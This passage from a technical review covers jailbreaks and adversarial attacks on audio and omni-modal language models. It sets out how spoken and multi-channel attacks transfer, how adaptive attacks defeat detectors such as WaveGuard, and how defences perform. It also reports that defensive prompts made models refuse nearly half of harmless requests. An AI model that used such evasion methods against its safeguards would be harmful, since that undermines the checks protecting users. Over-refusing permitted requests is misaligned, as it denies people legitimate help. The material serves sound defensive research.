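| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |

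The scores fit the bound, and InteractiveOmni, whose text and speech vectors lie far apart, resisted spoken jailbreaks much better than written ones. But D predicts the size of the drop poorly. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although ReNeLLM's divergence was 15 times as large. ReNeLLM's prompts depend on formatting, which a synthetic voice can't read out faithfully, so the spoken prompts may differ in content from the written ones.

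The bound works in both directions. If a model refuses a written request and represents the spoken version the same way, it should refuse the spoken version too, as happens with the plain requests in the table. Fixing a weakness in text may therefore help with speech, as long as the vectors match.

Some products accept only speech, so an attacker can't refine a text prompt on them. To test this case, Chen and colleagues collected PAP prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and played spoken versions to four other models. PAP averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for two attacks that need only audio access. The comparison favours PAP, because its prompts had already succeeded on one model, while the audio attacks were tested on every request.

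In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence of carry-over, though they interpret it differently. They ran eight jailbreak methods on twelve audio-language models, and AdvWave was the strongest, with an average success rate of 96.2%. They conclude that models fail when the signal is manipulated directly. However, their main results use the version of AdvWave that Kang and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, which only rewords the request, here over 30 rounds. The 96.2% therefore shows how well rewording works and is only weak evidence about altered waveforms.

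A model that resists attacks in text may still be vulnerable to attacks through images or audio. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on some leading models succeeded almost 0% of the time with text alone, but more than 75% of the time with simple visual or acoustic changes. Just converting technical requests to speech succeeded 25% of the time.

### What a test plan needs

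A full test plan for text, sound and picture has seven combinations of channels. Four of them involve more than one channel, and in those the altered channels can either agree or disagree, which makes eleven attacked conditions in total. Each combination also needs a control with the same channels but harmless content.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of attacks. If a model can answer from the picture, altering the sound may seem harmless only because the question didn't depend on the sound. The test set therefore needs questions that depend on each channel, and the tester should confirm this by removing the channel. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, adding a voice to the on-screen text had no effect on the attack's success rate for visual questions but raised it from 12% to 18% for audio questions.

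A model can also pass because it didn't understand the input. PandaGPT hardly ever gave the answer named by the added voice on MMA-Bench, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, correct for this by first asking the model to describe each input. They then compute

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

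If a model understands 60 of 100 spoken requests and answers 15 of those harmfully, the ordinary success rate is 15%, but the conditional rate, which counts only the requests it understood, is 25%. If the model understood more requests and still answered the same share of them harmfully, the ordinary rate would rise while the conditional rate stayed the same.

Matched budgets are harder to define. An attacker who uses two channels may succeed simply because they can change more. Suppose the loss rises by g₁ for each unit of change in the sound and by g₂ for each unit in the picture. If the attacker has a separate limit for each channel, the two effects add. If the squares of the changes must add up to at most r², the best combined attack raises the loss by

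r · √(g₁² + g₂²)

If the squares of the two perturbation sizes must add up to r² and the channels are equally sensitive, splitting the budget evenly has 41% more effect than putting it all into one channel. If the sizes themselves must add up to r, splitting gains nothing, and the attacker does best by putting the whole budget into the more sensitive channel. Separate limits on each channel describe what a real attacker can do, while a shared limit shows whether combining the channels is itself harmful. Text tokens and sound amplitude have no common unit, so Krishnan and colleagues varied the lengths of the suffix and the recording and reported results for every combination.

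The number of attempts is also part of the attack budget. *JALMBench* counts PAP as successful if any of 40 versions of a request works. If each version had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed 55% of the time. Another method in the benchmark gets 600 versions, so an independent 0.5% chance for each would produce at least one success 95% of the time. When attacks get such different numbers of tries, their rankings partly reflect that difference.

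A control should differ from the attack only in its content. On WorldSense, random noise and random speech left Qwen2.5-Omni-7B giving the target answer about 16% and 17% of the time, close to its rate on untouched videos. Speech that stated the target answer raised this to 64%, so the words caused the change. Controls can also show that an attack has a different effect from the one intended. A spoken assurance that a video was safe cut the model's detection of harmful videos from 26% to 8%, but it also made the model less likely to label harmless videos as harmful, so it pushed all answers towards "harmless" rather than specifically hiding harmful content.

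Finally, the tests need an attacker who adapts. A stored collection of attacks shows how a model handles inputs made for other models, possibly years earlier. An adaptive tester optimises attacks against the current model with its defences switched on, across every channel a real attacker could reach.

### What the benchmarks cover

*JALMBench* contains 245,355 recordings and directly compares written and spoken requests. Plain harmful requests succeeded 17.0% of the time when written and 21.5% when spoken. One of its attacks splits the harmful content between the two channels by leaving a word out of the text and supplying it in the audio. The benchmark has no images.

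Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) test only the sound in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, applying 20 kinds of edit to spoken requests, such as changes of speed, pitch, accent and background noise. Their results show that even within one channel, testing one change at a time can miss failures. Almost every edit, applied alone, left the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio unchanged or lower. When they tried combinations of edits, the rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, and for GPT-4o-Audio it rose from 0.7% to 8.4%. Some of that rise may come from the larger number of attempts.

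Omni-SafetyBench comes closest to testing combinations of channels. Pan and colleagues turned 972 harmful requests into 24 versions each, covering text, image, video and speech alone and together. If images and videos count as one visual channel, these versions cover six of the seven possible combinations of text, visuals and speech, missing only visuals and speech without text. The table gives conditional attack success rates for five of the eleven models.

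| Model | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

VITA-1.5 looks like the safest of the five models when tested one channel at a time, but it is among the least safe on combinations. Testing only single channels would have missed the worst case for all eleven models, because each had its lowest safety score on a combination of channels (three channels for seven models and two for the other four).

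These inputs express harmful requests in different forms, and Pan and colleagues state that none of them is an adversarial jailbreak. The benchmark therefore measures how far ordinary refusals carry over to mixed inputs. It can't show what an attacker could achieve by optimising several channels together, as Krishnan and colleagues did.

Image benchmarks cover more recent commercial models. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) published *PHANTOM*, a set of 47,524 ready-made attacks that pair an image with text. They made the attacks on open models and tested them on six closed ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the set contains no audio.

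| Benchmark | Channels altered | Combinations of channels | Attacks adapted to the model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JALMBench | Text, sound | One attack that splits a request | Mostly prepared in advance |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Sound | None, but combines edits to the sound | Repeated queries in an additional experiment |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Text, sound, picture | Six of seven | None |
| PHANTOM | Text, picture | Text with picture | On open models; closed models get the same files |

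### What official documents require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers and testers a shared vocabulary for adversarial examples and describes ways to reduce the risk. It is guidance, so developers are not required to follow it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address inputs designed to make the model err, explicitly including adversarial examples. A general chat assistant doesn't count as high-risk under the Act merely because it accepts images and audio.

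These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify which channels to test together.

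## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A defence can screen or clean a recording before the model receives it, train the model to withstand perturbations, or limit the damage that a misled model can do. Many defences do well against attacks that existed before them. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation to get past it. Defences can also slow a system down, make it less accurate on ordinary speech, or cause it to refuse harmless requests.

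### Comparing two transcripts of one recording

A small change to a recording often breaks an adversarial example, because the perturbation depends on exact sample values. The transcript of ordinary speech usually stays the same after such a change. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to detect adversarial examples.

1. Transcribe the recording x as it arrives.
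2. Apply a transformation g to the recording and transcribe the result.
3. Compute the character error rate between the two transcripts.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate exceeds a threshold.

Five transformations were tested. The first three were lowering and then restoring the sampling rate, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and weakening the lowest and highest frequencies. The fourth converted the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilt the sound from it. The fifth was linear predictive coding, which represents each short stretch of speech as the settings of a simplified vocal tract and then synthesises the speech from those settings.

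The detector was right in 95% to 100% of cases for three targeted attacks (one by Carlini and Wagner, two by Qin and colleagues) and in 83% to 92% for a universal perturbation. Universal perturbations are harder to detect because they garble the original sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one. The system has to transcribe everything twice, though it can run both transcriptions at the same time. The transformations themselves took less than 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for one transcription by DeepSpeech on the same processor.

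An attacker who knows about the detector needs both transcripts to match the target t, and can minimise

L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t)

Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can apply the real rounding when computing the loss and ignore it when computing the gradient. This shortcut failed for the mel conversion and for linear predictive coding, so Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of both. The table shows the results on DeepSpeech. Without a detector, the perturbation needed an average peak of only 81 units out of 32,768, or −45.3 decibels relative to the speech.

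| Transformation | Average peak of the perturbation | Relative to the speech | Area under the curve | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker low and high frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 50% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 50% |
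| Mel spectrogram and back | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 50% |

A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and an area under the curve of 0.11 is worse, because the detector rates attacked recordings as less suspicious than ordinary ones. The attacker has optimised the recording so that its transcript stays the same when the samples are rounded, while the transcript of ordinary speech loses a few letters.

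The mel conversion forces the attacker to raise the perturbation's peak from about 0.5% of the speech's peak to about 18%, which listeners should notice. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust even against an attacker with full knowledge. That holds only if the attacker has to keep the perturbation quiet, which a user attempting a jailbreak doesn't. The study's attack also limited the peak without using masking thresholds. Masking can make even a stronger perturbation sound cleaner, so a masked adaptive attack might be less audible than these figures suggest.

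*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2019) proposed a detector that transcribes the beginning of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two nearly match for ordinary speech, but they may differ for an adversarial example because its perturbation was optimised for the whole recording.

The original evaluation of this check included attackers with partial knowledge of it, some of whom optimised for a different cutting point from the detector's. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Hussain and colleagues, the new attack included several cutting points in the CTC loss at once and fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation. The original evaluation was adaptive but not thorough enough. A defence may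 survive its inventors' own attack only because that attack is weak, and finding out requires further attempts by other people.

### Cleaning the recording

Purification tries to remove the perturbation rather than detect it. AudioPure, the diffusion-based cleaner, adds noise to mask the perturbation and then tries to remove both. The noise has to be stronger than the perturbation but weak enough to leave the words recognisable, so a louder attack forces the defender to damage the speech more.

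AudioPure did best of the cleaning methods against T-SemAttack, the transfer attack on speech encoders. The attack wasn't optimised against any of these methods, although *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* presents the experiment as a test of adaptive defence. The same experiment tested three WaveGuard transformations, which left the word error rate between 56% and 73%. Changing the recording's speed did more harm than good, producing an error rate of 58% even on speech with only random noise added, which other methods cleaned up almost completely.

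An attacker who has a copy of the cleaning model can compute gradients through it. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested this attack on a spoken dialogue model whose input first passed through Demucs, a noise-removal network. The attacker forced a chosen response in 53.7% of attempts, compared with 91.7% without Demucs.

Random changes are harder to plan for, but an attacker can average over them, just as attacks through the air average over rooms. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied strong random transformations to attacked images, and accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of models trained to resist attacks. However, their attacker had the model's weights and gradients but didn't know about the transformations. The noise that stopped most of the spoken jailbreaks in *SpeechGuard* was also tested against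 attacks made without knowledge of it.

### What a certificate guarantees

A better attack might defeat any of these defences. Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. The defender adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the input, runs the model on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. Suppose this answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. The most common answer then stays the same for every perturbation with

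‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For probabilities of 90% and 10%, these numbers are 1.28 and −1.28, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to 1.28σ.

The certificate covers every attack within that radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The certified answer may still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations. The defender estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

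For sound, the certified radius is very small compared with the noise. One second of noise has a Euclidean norm of about σ · √16,000, or 126σ, while the certified perturbation has a norm of 1.28σ. The defender's noise must be about 40 decibels stronger than the perturbation it protects against. To certify one second of speech against a perturbation 30 decibels weaker than the speech, the defender would have to add noise 10 decibels stronger than the speech. Longer recordings widen the gap, because the norm of the noise grows with length while the radius stays the same.

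Transcripts add another difficulty, because a vote counts two of them as the same answer only if every word matches. If noise leaves each word of a 20-word sentence intact with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, only 36% of the noisy copies give the correct sentence. That is short of a majority, even though the copies get 95% of the words right on average. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj adapted smoothing to speech recognisers by voting on words. The formula above doesn't apply directly to such a vote, because an added or missing word shifts the positions of all later words. Smoothing also makes ordinary transcription less accurate.

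Shamsaie and Modarressi avoid the problem of long outputs by certifying a much simpler decision. A language model sorts the dialogue model's responses into nine types, and the certificate guarantees only that the type stays the same. The wording or a crucial detail could still change.

They add the noise to the model's internal vectors for the sound, just before it rounds them to codes, and run 1,000 noisy copies for each decision. Even if all 1,000 agree, they can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true probability is at least 99.31%. With σ at 0.25, this limits the radius to

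0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 0.616

Shamsaie and Modarressi certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. The proof applies to changes in the internal vectors. They estimate that this radius corresponds to sound about 26 decibels below the masking threshold, or a twentieth of the threshold's amplitude, but this conversion isn't part of the proof. Their attacks used perturbations from 20 decibels below the threshold up to the threshold itself, so the proof covers none of them.

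The paper's main result is a measurement on a separate version of the model that uses no smoothing when it runs. Training added noise to the internal vectors and noise shaped like the masking threshold to the waveform, and taught the model to respond the same way with and without the noise. In the table, a hijack forces a chosen response and a mute attack keeps the model silent. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the defence.

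| Defence | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | Word error rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% |
| Demucs | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 7.9% |
| Training with plain noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing the input | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| Training with shaped noise | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

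Training with shaped noise gave the best protection and reduced accuracy the least. It took 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.4 times for training on attacks. But the result comes from one model. The hijack rate stayed below 9% at every attack strength tested, whereas Hussain and colleagues had raised the strength until WaveGuard failed. Without a test like theirs, it is hard to tell whether the new model is robust or whether the rounding to codes gives the attacker misleading gradients.

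### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. For each batch of recordings, the developers compute perturbations against the current model and then adjust its weights θ to lower the loss on the altered recordings:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Computing new perturbations at every step is expensive, and the developers normally have to repeat the process for every task.

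Mousavi and colleagues tried to do most of this work once. Many developers take a published speech model, keep its weights fixed and train only a small classifier on a weighted mix of its layers' outputs. An attack that moves this mixed vector by a distance r can't change the label if r is less than m, the distance to the nearest boundary between two labels. The researchers first reduced r by training the speech model on 100 hours of unlabelled speech so that attacks would not move any layer's output very far. They then increased m by adjusting the classifier using only ordinary recordings.

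The evaluation used four attacks that took the defence into account, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. A recording counted as correct only if its label stayed correct under all four. The table gives accuracy for wav2vec 2.0, first without and then with an attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Two-stage method | Adversarial training for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting keywords | 95.2% / 5.5% | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
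| Recognising what a command asks for | 94.1% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6% / 0.5% | 83.6% / 37.7% | 82.1% / 53.0% |
| Recognising emotion | 67.5% / 0.8% | 64.0% / 29.6% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy by two to four percentage points but greatly improves accuracy under attack. Results were similar for HuBERT and WavLM, two other speech models. Stabilising only the last layer helped much less, with keyword accuracy of 38.2% under attack, because a classifier can use the unprotected layers. Even with the full method, attacks made more than half of speaker identifications fail. All four tasks have a fixed set of labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would protect transcripts.

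ROSETok, the robust speech tokenizer in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, puts the defence in the component that feeds a language model. It was trained on about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech to reconstruct clean speech from noisy input, while keeping its internal vectors close to those of Whisper's encoder for the clean recording. A second version was then fine-tuned on 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

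The developers connected each tokenizer to a small language model that had to recognise spoken commands.

| Tokenizer | Score, clean speech | Score, random noise | Score, T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, trained on noise | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, also trained on the attack | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Results for StableToken, an earlier tokenizer designed to resist noise, show that robustness to random noise is a poor predictor of robustness to attack. ROSETok's score of 62.4 is more informative than its 77.9, because the version that scored 77.9 was fine-tuned on the attack used to test it and the other version was not trained on that attack. Both scores measure robustness to transferred attacks, whose perturbations target other encoders. The main experiments don't test the case where an attacker has ROSETok's weights and could optimise against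 it directly.

Models with several channels raise the question of where to spend the training effort. Zhang and colleagues had estimated a channel's vulnerability as the size of its gradient times the size of its features. Their training method, VARMAT, adds a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss:

β · Σ ‖∇L with respect to zₘ‖, summed over the channels m

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A channel with a large gradient contributes most to the sum, so training works hardest on it. They left the size of the features out of the penalty, because the model could otherwise lower it by shrinking the features towards zero and losing the information in them.

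Zhang and colleagues report robustness gains of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets. Their attacks alter encoded features, so the gains may not hold when an attack alters the recording or picture itself. Penalising gradients can also weaken the signal that gradient attacks follow without removing the nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. Attacks that use no gradient would reveal such a false improvement.

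Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy, both with and without attacks, as Malik and colleagues found when they applied it to a language model with an ordinary image encoder. It helped only when they started from an encoder that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text. Their experiments cover only images, but audio-language models also have an encoder in front of a language model.

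### Guards and prompts for audio-language models

Developers can also protect an audio-language model without retraining it. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes several methods that change the model's internal values or its input. SPIRIT finds the internal units that react most strongly to adversarial inputs, then replaces their values or sets them to zero while the model runs. SARSteer pushes the internal vectors in a direction associated with refusing. ALMGuard adds a perturbation to selected mel bands of the input to trigger the model's own safety behaviour.

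A guard model is a separate classifier that blocks suspicious input before it reaches the main model. A defensive prompt is simply a written instruction that tells the model to watch for harmful requests. The same paper compares one guard, the Whisper-based VoiceShield, with a defensive prompt on ten openly available models. A synthetic voice read out 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the models received no text from the user. The researchers tried five attacks:

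- **Literal:** the voice reads out an explicit jailbreak prompt.
- **Narrative:** the request is part of a story or a role-play.
- **Dilution:** harmless material surrounds the request.
- **Voice variation:** the attacker tries 20 versions that differ in language, accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking rate.
- **Signal variation:** the attacker tries 20 versions with changes such as pitch, tempo, noise or echo.

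The last two count as successful if any of the 20 versions works.

| Attack | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Voice variation | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal variation | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average given in the paper | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
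| Average of the five attacks | 28.0% | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The paper's figures are labelled an attack average, but they include the plain requests. Excluding those requests raises all three averages without changing the ranking.

The guard stopped almost all the literal jailbreaks but almost none of the voice variations. Repeated attempts help explain this, since only one of the 20 versions has to get past the guard. But signal variation also had 20 attempts and succeeded half as often, so repetition alone doesn't explain why voice variation was the strongest attack. Preparing and testing the voice variations took 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for the narrative attack, so the narrative attack may be more practical when time is short.

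The defensive prompt protected much better than the guard, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Per 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the guard prevented about 9 harmful answers and caused about 14 extra refusals, while the prompt prevented about 20 and caused 29. Both defences therefore caused roughly 1.5 extra refusals for each harmful answer they prevented.

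Extra refusals would matter more in everyday use, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 200 harmful answers per million requests and cause about 290,000 extra refusals. The real number of extra refusals should be lower, because the harmless requests in this benchmark are designed to touch on the same topics as the harmful ones.

The comparison included no optimised perturbations and no attacker with access to the weights. The results therefore show how well guards and prompts work against rewording and changes of voice, not against adversarial examples in the strict sense. Both defences also look for harmful requests, so they have little to detect in an injected instruction that breaks no safety rule.

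### Checking the channels and limiting the consequences

When a model has several input channels, a defender can check whether they agree. Yang and colleagues' fusion layers do this for classifiers with three channels, and they remained effective against an attacker who knew about them. For omni-modal language models, such a check has so far only been proposed. An operator could, for instance, transcribe the soundtrack with a separate speech recogniser and compare the transcript with the main model's interpretation of the audio.

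Checking that a video's sound matches its picture won't stop an attacker who controls both, because the attacker can make them agree. The matching voice and on-screen text in Chen and Ghadiyaram's experiments would have passed such a check. Many legitimate videos would fail it, since background music or narration doesn't match the picture.

The remaining option is to assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what they can trigger. The software around the model could treat a third party's recording as material to process, not as a source of commands. Once such a recording enters the conversation, the software would block sensitive tools, or ask the user before sending an email or downloading a file. A perturbation that changes what the model requests can't change a rule enforced outside the model. The restriction would have to last until the conversation ends, because an injected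 instruction can survive in the model's earlier answers.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation stopped some of the AudioHijack attacks, but the model generated them without any external rule requiring it to, so a stronger attack might suppress them. Confirmation is also inconvenient when the user wants a recording to trigger an action, such as adding the appointment from a voice message to a calendar.
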